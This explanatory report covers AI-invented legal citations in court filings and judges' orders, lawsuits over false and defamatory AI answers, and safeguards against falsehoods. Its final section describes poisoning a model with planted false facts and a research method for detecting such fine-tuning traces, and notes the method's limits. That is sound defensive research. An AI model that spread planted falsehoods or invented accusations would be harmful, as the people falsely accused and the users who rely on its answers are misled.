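The three federal counts are fairly close, but Charlotin has more than twice as many state decisions as Westlaw. The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025) notes that most American lawsuits are in state trial courts, whose opinions rarely reach Westlaw. But state courts supply only about a third of Charlotin's American entries.

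A Canadian count has similar gaps. Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, searched public decisions for phrases that judges use when they can't find a cited case. Between 1 January 2024 and 10 March 2026, Canadian courts and tribunals identified at least 211 nonexistent cases in 111 decisions. Seven of the decisions were from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 24 from the first ten weeks of 2026. In 54 of the 111, the judge mentioned fictitious cases without identifying them, so the true number is probably higher. In 29, the court did not establish whether AI was the source, and people can also produce false citations by mistake or on purpose.

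Macintosh Zheng calls the problem systemic, while Charlotin says, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." The counts don't settle the disagreement. Both men have developed software for checking citations, so neither has an obvious commercial reason to understate the problem.

### Who files them

Most of the known filings come from people representing themselves. The table compares Charlotin's American entries, which Vaquill sorted by type of party, with the Canadian count and a British collection that Lee (2026) describes in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*.

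| Country | Period covered | Entries | Filed without a lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | to 10 October 2026 | 1,492 | 885 (59%) |
| United Kingdom | to October 2026 | 100 | 64 (64%) |
| Canada | January 2024 to March 2026 | 111 | 87 (78%) |

Matthew Lee, a barrister, includes suspected and disputed cases in his collection, and he counts lawyers representing themselves as people without a lawyer. Nearly half of his entries come from employment tribunals and the First-tier Tribunal, which hears disputes over matters such as tax. He warns that the percentages describe his collection and don't show which group makes more errors. Comparing error rates would require knowing how many filings each group makes.

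People without a lawyer may also have trouble checking a citation. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* explains that many US opinions are behind the paywalls of Westlaw or Lexis. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, so courts there can reasonably expect everyone to check whether a case exists. But the Canadian figures suggest that free access isn't enough. Macintosh Zheng argues that someone who doesn't know that chatbots invent cases has no reason to look up a well-formatted citation.

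Lawyers account for 587 of the American entries. There were 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to early October. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* covers 114 cases involving lawyers or paralegals, decided between June 2023 and early October 2025. She identified 129 firms behind the filings, counting government offices. Half were lawyers practising alone, and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two had more than 1,000. The plaintiff's side submitted the filing in 56% of the cases and the defendant's side in 31%.

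Pfefferkorn did not compare these shares with the share of all court filings that small firms produce. She describes the American profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so these firms would make up much of the list even if every firm made errors at the same rate. Large firms may also have more people to catch false citations before filing. She suggests that overworked lawyers with little support turn to AI to save time, which is plausible, but her data don't test it.

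Some lawyers cite invented cases again after a warning. When a court told an Alabama lawyer about an invented precedent, he promised that it wouldn't happen again. He then cited "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence", according to a judge quoted in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*.

### What the records reveal about the tools

Court records seldom identify the AI tool used. In Pfefferkorn's study, only 34 of the 114 cases named one. Eighteen involved ChatGPT, six Westlaw's AI tools and three those from LexisNexis. In Vaquill's later count, 117 of the 587 lawyer entries named a tool. About half of the 117 mentioned ChatGPT, and 30 to 40 mentioned a product sold to lawyers. The tools can't be ranked by reliability from these numbers, since ChatGPT may appear most often only because more lawyers use it.

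A tool named in a court record isn't always the source of the error. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a 2026 appeal, the lawyer named two legal research services among her sources, but the court did not determine which one produced the false material. Judges usually need to decide only whether the lawyer checked the filing, so they have little reason to find out what the lawyer typed, whether the tool searched for documents or which version of the model answered. Without those details, a court record can show that a case is invented but not why the model invented it.

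A person can also pick up an invented case without opening a chatbot. In Britain, a senior crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court in 2026. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes an article saying that *The Guardian* understood the precedent came from an AI response shown during an internet search. The judges called the prosecutor's explanation of how she came to rely on the case "unsatisfactory".

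### Invented witnesses and research

In September 2026, the New Mexico Supreme Court held a defense lawyer in contempt over a brief he had written with ChatGPT to appeal his client's murder conviction. The brief contained testimony from four people who did not exist, two of them police officers (Bot Mutiny, *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief*, 2026). It also attributed invented testimony to three other people and misrepresented two real court decisions. The lawyer admitted he hadn't checked the facts or the law before signing the brief.

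Some of the invented evidence would have hurt the lawyer's own client. It included testimony from a man that the defendant had threatened him, and from his wife about the threats. The court said the lawyer had shown "a lack of concern for his client" (Scarcella, 2026, *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*).

Invented testimony can be harder to detect than an invented precedent. A legal database can show within seconds that a case doesn't exist, but someone has to go through the transcript to check what a witness said at trial.

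Expert evidence can also contain fabricated citations. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a challenge to Minnesota's law against election deepfakes, the state submitted a declaration from a Stanford professor who studies misinformation. The declaration cited two academic articles that didn't exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. The professor, who had used GPT-4o while drafting, explained that he had left "cite" in his notes as a reminder to add references, and that the model had probably taken it as an instruction to supply them. The judge excluded the declaration in January 2025. Courts rely on experts partly because they can't easily assess the research themselves, so false references are a problem even when they don't prove the expert's opinions wrong.

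AI can also distort evidence without inventing a person or a source. In an English assault case, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother and asked it to write "the most tear-jerking" personal statement, designed to achieve the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way, but it rejected the offender's attempt to challenge his four-year sentence. The case is one of at least 25 in England and Wales in 2026 that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found in published judgments, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). Some of the 25 involve undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools rather than invented law or facts.

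### When opponents and judges miss the error

Courts rely on each side to check the other's arguments. This safeguard weakens when both sides use AI without checking its output. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute in Mississippi over a lawyer's fees, both sides filed briefs with citations that AI had invented. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that Judge Sharion Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case on 8 June 2026 and criticised their "practice of blindly relying on technology".

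A false citation can have convincing details. An Arizona judge found that 12 of the 19 cases cited in one brief were fabricated, misleading or unsupported. Three of the nonexistent cases had case numbers and the initials of real judges from that court, according to Cronkite News (2025). LawNext's *AI Hallucinations Strike Again* (2025) describes a special master (someone a court appoints to handle part of a lawsuit) who found a brief's authorities persuasive, looked them up to learn more, and discovered that they didn't exist. He said he had almost included them in a judicial order.

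Invented material has also entered judges' own decisions. In July 2025, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew an opinion in a securities lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. The opinion attributed false quotations to earlier court decisions and cited a New York case that nobody could find. It also quoted the company's chief executive as saying that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing", although the plaintiffs had never alleged that he said it. A law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the judge's policy, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025).

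The same month, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi replaced an order that misquoted state law and mentioned four people who did not appear in the case. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* lists the errors. Wingate later said that a law clerk had used the AI search engine Perplexity to summarise the case file, and that the court had published an early draft by mistake, according to the ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. In both cases, lawyers for the parties pointed out the errors.

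Charlotin's database contains several more decisions of this kind. In May 2026, the Georgia Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order in *Payne v. State*. The case involved two invented authorities, and its database entry lists both the prosecutor and the judge as having used AI. In April, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on nonexistent authorities. In India, a party alleged that a tribunal had cited several Supreme Court judgments that nobody could verify, and the Supreme Court ordered an affidavit listing them. The database still marks this entry as an allegation.

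A false citation in a judge's decision is more dangerous than one in a brief, because later lawyers and judges may treat the decision as a source of law. Investors suing another company, Outlook Therapeutics, cited the CorMedix opinion, which contained invented material, to support their case. Outlook's lawyers objected that the opinion contained "pervasive and material inaccuracies", and the investors stopped relying on it, according to Today's General Counsel's *Judge Withdraws Opinion After Fabricated Quotes and Legal Errors Are Exposed*. Checking that the opinion existed would not have exposed the problem, because the opinion itself was real.

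Neals later issued a new CorMedix opinion that didn't mention the errors. Wingate removed his original order from the public record. These steps make it less likely that someone will rely on the false text, but also make it harder for later readers to find out what went wrong.

### How an invented case enters a legal database

A judge who exposes an invented case may have to quote it, which puts its name and citation into a real court decision. In *Mata*, Castel attached a copy of the fake *Varghese* opinion, watermarked to warn readers not to cite it. Westlaw and Lexis copied its full text into their databases and added links to the citations inside it, which also referred to fake cases. Within a few days both companies had replaced the text with an image of the opinion and added a warning.

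Westlaw and Lexis now keep invented citations in the decisions that discuss them, because the citations are part of the official record, but both try not to link them. In a notice, Westlaw warns of "unverified citations, likely generated by AI tools" and explains that they are not attributable to the court. In June 2026, Lexis was introducing a new notice and a red exclamation mark in a pink triangle. It also planned to mark the first suspected citation and state whether the case, its name, a quotation or the holding was fictional.

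An invented case can have a real citation. A model might make up the parties' names but give a volume and page where an unrelated decision begins. Software that follows the numbers then links the false name to the real decision, as both databases have occasionally done. A reader who sees the link may assume that the case exists, and would discover the mismatch only by opening the link.

The precautions seem to have worked so far for *Varghese*. UNC Law Library found that other courts had cited *Mata* 289 times according to Lexis, or 265 according to Westlaw. Only one court had cited *Varghese*, in *Fletcher v. Experian*, as an example of the danger. The search covered court decisions, so it could have missed a citation in a brief that no judge discussed.

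There is no publicly documented example of a chatbot taking an invented case from one of these database entries. Such an error would be hard to trace. Training text may now include *Varghese* through the court's opinion or news coverage, so a model that cited it could be repeating a falsehood it learned rather than making one up. A warning on the document might not prevent this, because such notices had little effect in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues.

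If a model with search turned off reproduces several arbitrary details from the opinion attached to *Mata*, such as its docket number, the model almost certainly learned them from a copy of the opinion.

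## Lawsuits over false statements made by AI systems

A false AI answer about a real person or company can harm someone who took no part in the conversation and may never have seen it, whereas an invented precedent mostly harms the person who files it. By June 2026, the law professor Eugene Volokh had counted nine American lawsuits over such answers, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026). In February, the law firm Quinn Emanuel's briefing *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026) reported that early results favoured AI developers. Judges in Munich, Delaware and Illinois have since ruled against Google, though the two American rulings only let the claims continue.

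### What an American claimant must prove

The claimant generally has to show that the defendant made a false statement of fact about them, that it reached someone else, that the defendant was at fault, and that the statement caused harm. For example, Corvane Ferries might sue in the United States after an American company's chatbot tells a stranger that a court fined Corvane £40,000.

For a claim to succeed, the statement must be false and a reasonable reader must be able to take it as fact. AI companies warn users that answers may contain mistakes, then argue in court that nobody should have taken those answers as fact.

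Publication is harder to prove than it would be against a newspaper, which prints the same text for everyone. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, usually in private. Corvane may know only of the answers its own staff received, and those don't show that an outsider read the claim.

Fault is the hardest element to prove. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The proof must be clear and convincing, and in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the Delaware judge Adams (2026) adds that when the defendant is a company, it must show that the people responsible for the publication had that state of mind. A private person or business usually has to prove only negligence. No employee read the sentence about Corvane before the chatbot produced it, so nobody at the chatbot's maker knew it was false, but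 Corvane could argue that the maker designed or tested the chatbot carelessly. Corvane could also report the false answer and see whether the chatbot kept giving it. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025), Volokh treats such a warning as possible evidence of actual malice.

The rules on harm vary by state. Delaware presumes harm from some kinds of accusation, while Tennessee requires evidence of it. If a reader checks the false statement and rejects it, the claimant has little harm to show.

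### Whether Section 230 covers generated text

Section 230 is a 1996 federal law that bars courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a forum user posts that a court fined Corvane, Corvane can sue the user but not the forum. A site loses this protection for material it helped create.

An AI company could argue that other people wrote the text its model learned from and that the user's prompt shaped the answer. Courts have protected some automatic editing. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled for Google over a search snippet that joined a man's name to words from an unrelated case about indecency with a child.

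But a snippet copies words from an existing page, while a model can write a sentence that appears nowhere else. If no one else ever claimed that a court fined Corvane, no one else provided that information. Volokh and Bambauer conclude in *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. When Google asked Adams to dismiss Starbuck's case, it didn't rely on Section 230, and it accepted for the purposes of that motion that AI output can be defamatory, so her ruling doesn't settle either question.

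A company that loses Section 230 immunity may still have a First Amendment defense. In *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), Crowell & Moring argues that if a platform's own features fall outside Section 230, they should count as the platform's own protected expression, but doubts that courts will accept this argument. In *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh would give AI output as much protection as the *New York Times* has, which is substantial but still allows newspapers to lose libel cases.

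### Why OpenAI won in Georgia

Mark Walters hosts *Armed American Radio*. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a lawsuit that had nothing to do with Walters. ChatGPT first replied that it couldn't open the link, but after further questions it wrote that the complaint accused Walters of fraud and embezzlement. When the journalist asked for the full text, ChatGPT made up an entire complaint with a wrong case number, according to extracts from Walters's lawsuit that The Volokh Conspiracy published. ABA Journal reports that the journalist established within about an hour and a half that the accusations were untrue, and never published them.

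In May 2025 the Georgia court granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial. Tedone (2026) explains in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that the court gave three reasons, each enough on its own to defeat the claim.

First, no reasonable reader in the journalist's position could have taken the answer as fact. He had received fictional answers from a chatbot before, had accepted terms warning of incorrect output, and had just read that the program couldn't open the document.

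Second, Walters failed to prove fault, even under the easier standard of negligence. He argued that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could hallucinate. But he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false. This reason also applies to cases where the reader is not a sceptical journalist, because developers know that their models make errors but do not know in advance which sentences will be wrong.

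Third, Walters couldn't show that the answer had harmed him.

Walters had argued that a company shouldn't escape liability by attaching disclaimers to everything. In a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, he compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not" before passing on a rumour. The comparison has some force, since a listener may well believe the gossip. It didn't help Walters, because the only person known to have read the false statement about him had checked whether it was true.

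### Starbuck's 22 statements

Robby Starbuck is a filmmaker and activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes. He first complained to Google in December 2023, when he posted on X that its chatbot Bard had falsely linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him the same day. She wrote in February 2024 that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Starbuck sent two more notices on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and both reached Google's legal department.

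He is suing over 22 answers dated between 14 August and 17 October 2025, all after those notices. According to his complaint, Google's AI tools wrote that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had falsely claimed military service, and that he had shot a man in the leg. Google doesn't contend that any of this is true. The Bard answers are only background to the case, although Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes it as one about Bard.

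Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had not properly alleged publication, actual malice or damages. Judge Meghan Adams refused on 24 July 2026. At this stage, a Delaware judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and asks only whether a win is reasonably conceivable, a lower standard than federal courts apply.

Starbuck's evidence of publication included AI output stating that 2,843,917 users had received false information about him from the system. Google replied that he couldn't call the AI a habitual source of falsehoods and then rely on its output. Adams thought it was at least possible that the AI tracked its users and had counted them correctly. This is very doubtful, because public chatbots don't ordinarily have access to a log of other people's conversations, and a model can generate a false user count as easily as a false case citation. Starbuck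 also alleged that two people had approached him about things they had read in Google's AI answers.

His evidence of malice has the same weakness. He alleges that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google executives dislike. Google argued that manipulative prompts had produced this statement, but Adams wouldn't draw that inference in Google's favour. She called the theory "sensational" but declined to rule out, without evidence, that the AI could examine its own design and report it accurately. Calvert (2026) discusses this theory in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*.

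The notices are better evidence. If they identified the same falsehoods, and the people who could have corrected those falsehoods knew and did nothing, a jury could find actual malice without believing anything the AI wrote about itself. Neither side had given Adams the notices, so she didn't know what was in them. She also did not decide whether Google's legal department counts as responsible for AI answers.

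Google also relied on *Walters*, but Adams pointed out that the Georgia court had ruled after both sides gathered evidence. She had no record of which warnings Google's users saw. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement. The case can now proceed to discovery, in which the parties must exchange evidence. Starbuck will have to identify people who read the statements, and Google may have to reveal what it did about his complaints.

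### Warnings and links on a search page

The effect of warnings came up again in a case about AI Overviews. James Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997, then worked as an FBI informant against the suspected serial killer Larry Hall in return for a pardon. His memoir became the television series *Black Bird*. He alleges that in May and June 2025, people who searched for "Jimmy Keene net worth" or "Is Jimmy Keene still alive" read that he was serving a life sentence, in one version for murdering three women. The AI may have confused him with Hall. It cited a Wikipedia page that did not contain these claims.

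According to Law360's *Google* (2026), Google argued in January 2026 that its disclaimers would keep ordinary users from taking the answers as fact. Judge Thomas Durkin let most of the claim proceed on 14 September, and Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes his reasoning. Keene's lawyer had run test searches that showed no disclaimer, so whether one appeared was a factual dispute to resolve later. Google also argued that users could open the Wikipedia link and see the error. Durkin thought the link made matters worse, because readers would take a citation to mean that the summary reports what the source contains and that they needn't check it.

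The judge distinguished *Walters* on similar grounds. A journalist who asks a chatbot for written work and sees repeated signs of error is in a different position from someone who types a name into a search engine. If other judges agree, a false sentence could be grounds for a lawsuit when it appears above a company's search results, but not when the company's chatbot produces it.

Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes the amended complaint Keene filed on 14 October. He alleges that Google apologised privately in 2025 but that its AI Overviews kept producing false claims until late September 2026. These allegations matter because the court treats him as a limited public figure, who must prove actual malice. However, some of the newer statements are closer to the truth. One calls him a former "drug-dealing kingpin", which he denies, but he did receive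 a ten-year sentence for a drug conspiracy. Google had not responded when Bot Mutiny published its account on 15 October.

### Wolf River's lost contracts

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has the strongest evidence of harm. Its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers said they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. The government had never sued Wolf River. The company alleges that Google's AI Overviews cited many sources for the claim and that none of them contained it.

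One customer cancelled a contract worth $150,000 on 5 March 2025, even after the chief executive assured them the claim was false. Wolf River sued six days later. In a letter to Google, it put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million, and in June it estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. The 2024 figure alone equals the full price of about 165 such contracts, and a company loses only the profit on a cancelled contract. Wolf River will therefore need evidence of far more than one cancellation, though damage to its reputation may also count.

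No court has yet ruled on whether Google is liable in the case. Google moved it to federal court, but in January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to Minnesota's state court because Google had missed a 30-day deadline. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), Volokh calls the claim considerably stronger than some earlier ones, since Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and can point to lost business. Wolf River may need to prove only negligence, so it could win without showing that anyone at Google knew about the false answer.

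### The Munich ruling

Two publishers got a quicker remedy under German law, because a claimant seeking a court order to stop a false statement doesn't have to prove fault. The claimants were a Munich publishing house, which has 12 imprints, and one of its subsidiaries. In January 2026, a search for the house's name with the German word for "scam" produced AI Overviews linking the publishers to subscription traps and bills for phone calls that never happened. Google's autocomplete had suggested the search. The overviews cited an article warning about a different company.

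The publishers' lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to the address they had used and referred them to an online form. The lawyers used the form, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. A search on 10 February had produced much the same text, but later overviews told readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

According to Munich Regional Court I (2026), Google argued that it only ran a search engine that automatically displayed other people's information. It said it was therefore liable only after someone alerted it to an obvious violation, and that the publishers' letters didn't make the violation obvious. Google also pointed to critical customer reviews and said the text had since changed through machine learning.

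The court rejected this defense on 28 May 2026, in case 26 O 869/26. It held Google directly liable because the overviews were the company's own content. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives the court's reasons. The overviews had their own wording and contained claims found in no source. Treating them as search results would also leave people harmed by invented claims without a remedy, because there would be no author to sue and no false page to take down.

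The overviews had link icons beside individual passages and a menu with information about the source, but neither changed the result. A link can hardly make another website responsible for a claim it never made. According to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, the court also said that AI Overviews aren't essential to using the internet, unlike the search results they accompany. It therefore denied Google the protection that the EU's Digital Services Act gives to services that carry other people's content.

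The injunction bars Google from repeating the listed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation or detention of its managers for up to six months. The court refused to ban two of the statements that each publisher had asked it to prohibit, including the claim that they sold subscriptions unethically. Google must pay 80% of the costs. The ruling awards no damages and comes from a regional court in a preliminary proceeding. Google said on 12 June that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*). According to the law firm SKW Schwarz, a second German decision applies the same principle, that a provider is liable for an AI answer as if it had written it when readers would understand the answer as the provider's own statement.

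### Complaints about inaccurate personal data

People can also complain under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take reasonable steps to correct or delete data that is wrong. A complainant doesn't have to prove malice, lost income or that anyone else saw the error. But the regulation protects only living people, and the Munich court refused to apply it because the publishers were companies.

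The best-known complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year sentence. The answer also correctly included his home town and the number and sex of his children. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority, asking it to fine OpenAI and order the company to delete the output and adjust its model.

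By the time noyb filed the complaint, ChatGPT had begun searching the web for information about people and no longer gave that answer about Holmen. But noyb argued that the false information could remain in the model and that a disclaimer doesn't excuse a breach of the accuracy rule. In an earlier complaint, from 2024, noyb challenged a wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI had replied that it could block certain information from appearing but couldn't correct it. The right to correction is hard to apply because a model's weights hold no separate record of a birthday to edit.

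### Retrieved, distorted and invented claims

How a false statement reached the answer affects who is liable and what the claimant can prove. If the chatbot found the £40,000 fine on a blog and quoted the sentence, Corvane can sue the blogger. Under ordinary libel law, someone who repeats a false accusation is as liable as the person who first made it, but Section 230 usually protects an online service that passes on another person's words. An AI company's claim to that protection is strongest when its chatbot quotes a source. The company can also argue that it wasn't careless to rely on a page that looked reliable, an argument that would work better for a newspaper article than for an anonymous post.

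A paraphrase that changes the source's meaning weakens both arguments. Sergii Grybniak sued Google and Elon Musk's company X over AI answers stating that a federal court had found him responsible for fraud. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, the US financial regulator accused him of fraud, but the court ruled against him only for failing to register a securities offering. He settled the rest without admitting anything. The sources were real, but the AI answers overstated them. Newspapers often face libel claims of this kind, so judges can compare the summary with its source without a theory of how language models work.

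AI can also merge information about two subjects. In *Battle v. Microsoft*, the claimant alleged that Microsoft's AI had combined documents about two people with similar names. The combined statement may be false even though every source is accurate and no website has libelled anyone. Links to the sources make the error look well supported.

Section 230 helps the company least when its model made the claim up, because nobody else wrote it. Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?* describes *Murray v. Alphabet*, in which a Utah man alleges that accusations of sex crimes against him appeared only in an AI Overview. But fault can be harder to prove than in a case about a retrieved claim, because a court can judge an editor's decision to use an unreliable source, but nobody chose the invented sentence. The claimant has to show that the company was careless in building the system or ignored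 a warning. Adams noted that inventing a story or its sources can support a finding of malice. That inference makes sense for a reporter, who knows when a source is invented, but it doesn't fit well when a company's software invented the source.

A learned falsehood is the hardest to classify. Four of the 22 statements Starbuck challenges place him at the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Meta's chatbot had made the same false claim, and he had already sued Meta over it in a case that has since settled. News coverage of that lawsuit mentioned him and the riot together on many websites, so Google's AI could have picked up the association from articles explaining that the claim was false. Starbuck alleges that the statements were pure fabrication. Google's records of what its system retrieved might show which explanation is right, but a claimant can usually get those records only through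 discovery.

### Whether liability would make answers better

One argument for liability is that without it, the company harmed by a false statement bears the loss. Wolf River says that it lost customers because of answers it had no part in writing, and it will bear that loss unless Google can be held liable. Artificial Analysis's tests also suggest that developers have some control over how often their models guess. In the Munich case, the complaint may have led to a correction, since later overviews distinguished the publisher from the other company. However, the change came before the judgment, and Google attributed it to machine learning.

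The opposite worry is that companies would suppress true answers as well. Suppose a company earns v from a correct answer about someone's misconduct and loses L on average from a false one. If p is the probability that the answer is true, answering pays only when

p > L/(v + L).

If a correct answer earns one cent, and one false accusation in a million leads to a $1 million loss, then the expected loss per false accusation, L, is $1 and the threshold for answering is about 99%. The company would do better to withhold an accusation that is 98% likely to be true, but a customer whom that answer would have saved from fraud bears the resulting loss. Kalai's proposed scoring of tests uses the same calculation, but here courts set the penalty.

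Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, expects companies to respond in this way, with AI search services no longer naming businesses whose identity is ambiguous. The Munich publishers might welcome that, but a new company with a common name might object if it disappeared from the answers its customers read. In a review for the law journal JOTWELL, John Goldberg of Harvard agrees with Volokh that AI companies are substantially more exposed to libel claims than traditional internet platforms, but he is less pessimistic than Volokh about the prospects.

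One possible compromise is to hold companies liable only if they fail to act after a complaint. This would require much less work than checking every sentence in advance, and it resembles the standard that American public figures must already meet. But a real fraudster can complain about a true answer as easily as Corvane can about a false one, and a company that fears a lawsuit may delete both. Google argued for such a rule in Munich, where it requested more information 22 days after the publishers' first letter. The rule also wouldn't address harm done before the first complaint, such as the contracts Wolf River had already lost when it learned what its customers were reading.

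## Technical safeguards and how well they test

A complaint can get a false answer corrected only after someone has read the answer. Developers can try to stop a falsehood earlier by filtering the training text, inspecting the trained model, screening the documents it retrieves, or checking the answer before a user sees it. Most published test results come from research prototypes, which are described in much more detail than the safeguards in companies' own products.

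### Filtering the training text

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, has one sentence on data cleaning, which mentions removing duplicates and classifying text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has one sentence on data cleaning, and the only purpose it mentions is reducing personal information. OpenAI's April card for GPT-5.5 (2026) had also mentioned "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure for the European market, still lists filtering for quality and safety, so the shorter wording in the system card doesn't mean that OpenAI now filters less.

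Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions checking whether its training text is true. The European form has questions about copyright and illegal content but none about accuracy, followed by an optional box for anything else about data processing. OpenAI marked that box as not applicable, and so did Anthropic in its *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026). Either company may be checking some facts without disclosing it.

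The methods OpenAI lists for removing illegal content include keyword rules, matching against known files, and classifiers. These methods work when unwanted material looks different from the rest, but a false sentence about a vaccine can use the same words as a true one. Giri and colleagues point out that classifiers for toxic language miss misinformation written in neutral, professional prose. Alber and colleagues, who got an OpenAI model to write their false medical articles, suspect that many AI safeguards depend too heavily on "red flag" vocabulary.

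Removing duplicates should help against a rumour that many sites copy word for word. It would do little against thousands of separately written articles, the kind that worked best in Slocum's experiments.

A developer can also choose sources that are hard to tamper with. Alber's team sorted the 22 parts of The Pile by whether a user could slip misinformation into them if someone rebuilt the collection today. They classed seven as vulnerable, including Common Crawl, GitHub and YouTube subtitles, and the other 15 as stable. But a stable source isn't necessarily accurate. Nobody can alter a medical book from 1900, but its advice may be dangerous. The team classed Wikipedia as stable because its editors police it, but warned that someone could time a false edit to coincide with a crawl. Court opinions also count as stable, but a new collection of them could include the fake *Varghese* opinion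 that the judge attached to his decision in *Mata*.

Dropping the vulnerable sources would also remove a lot of true text. OpenAI and Anthropic both still list Common Crawl among their sources.

### Looking for planted facts inside a model

If false text gets through, a developer might look for its effects in the trained model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an investigator could work out what a model had been fine-tuned on without seeing the training data. Of the 33 fine-tuned models, 20 had learned false facts from synthetic documents.

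The method compares a model before and after fine-tuning. The researchers ran both versions on 10,000 ordinary web texts that had nothing to do with the planted facts. They recorded the activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes each token, in a middle layer for the first five tokens. For each position j they calculated

δⱼ = average of (activations after fine-tuning − activations before).

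The researchers then made the difference, δ, readable in two ways. One technique finds the words that δ most resembles. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, these included "Culinary" and the Korean word for art. The other, called steering, adds a multiple of δ to the model's activations as it generates text. When the researchers asked the steered cake model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it began describing a method for baking cakes.

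The team tested how useful these traces were by giving them to GPT-5, which could also ask both versions of the model a few questions. Another model graded GPT-5's conclusions from 1 to 5. For a false-fact model, a grade of 2 required identifying only the topic, such as cake baking, while higher grades required identifying specific claims, such as the false advice to bake at 450 °F.

| What GPT-5 had to work with | Graded 2 or higher | Graded 4 or higher |
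|---|---|---|
| Traces and no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Traces and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| 50 questions and no traces | 39% | 1% |

The investigator could usually tell from the traces where to look, but seldom which statements the model had learned. The traces probably wouldn't show whether those statements were false either, because a model fine-tuned on accurate cake recipes should also be biased towards the topic of cakes.

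Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict them all a little better by always favouring cakes. To test this, the team reset the part of the activations that lay along δ to the original model's values. Three models then predicted the cake documents and other fine-tuning texts less well, and two of the three predicted ordinary web text better.

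This also explains why mixing in ordinary text weakens the signal. A constant bias towards cakes makes a model worse at predicting a football report, so training on both discourages that bias. Adding even 4,000 web texts to 40,000 false documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal numbers of each, GPT-5's average grade no longer rose above 2 in any setting. The models' belief in the false facts also weakened, sharply in one model and much less in the other two.

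A model can therefore still treat a falsehood as true after the trace of it is gone. Slocum's team used an equal mixture, and its model still treated most of the planted facts as true. This method should work worst in pretraining, where the false documents would be a tiny part of a very varied collection. Fine-tuning a model for general chat left little or no trace.

The investigator also needs the weights of both versions. The "before" version can be the raw pretrained model, which worked about as well in the team's test. But outsiders don't have the weights of either version of ChatGPT or Claude, so the method is better suited to a company checking a model that a supplier has fine-tuned for it.

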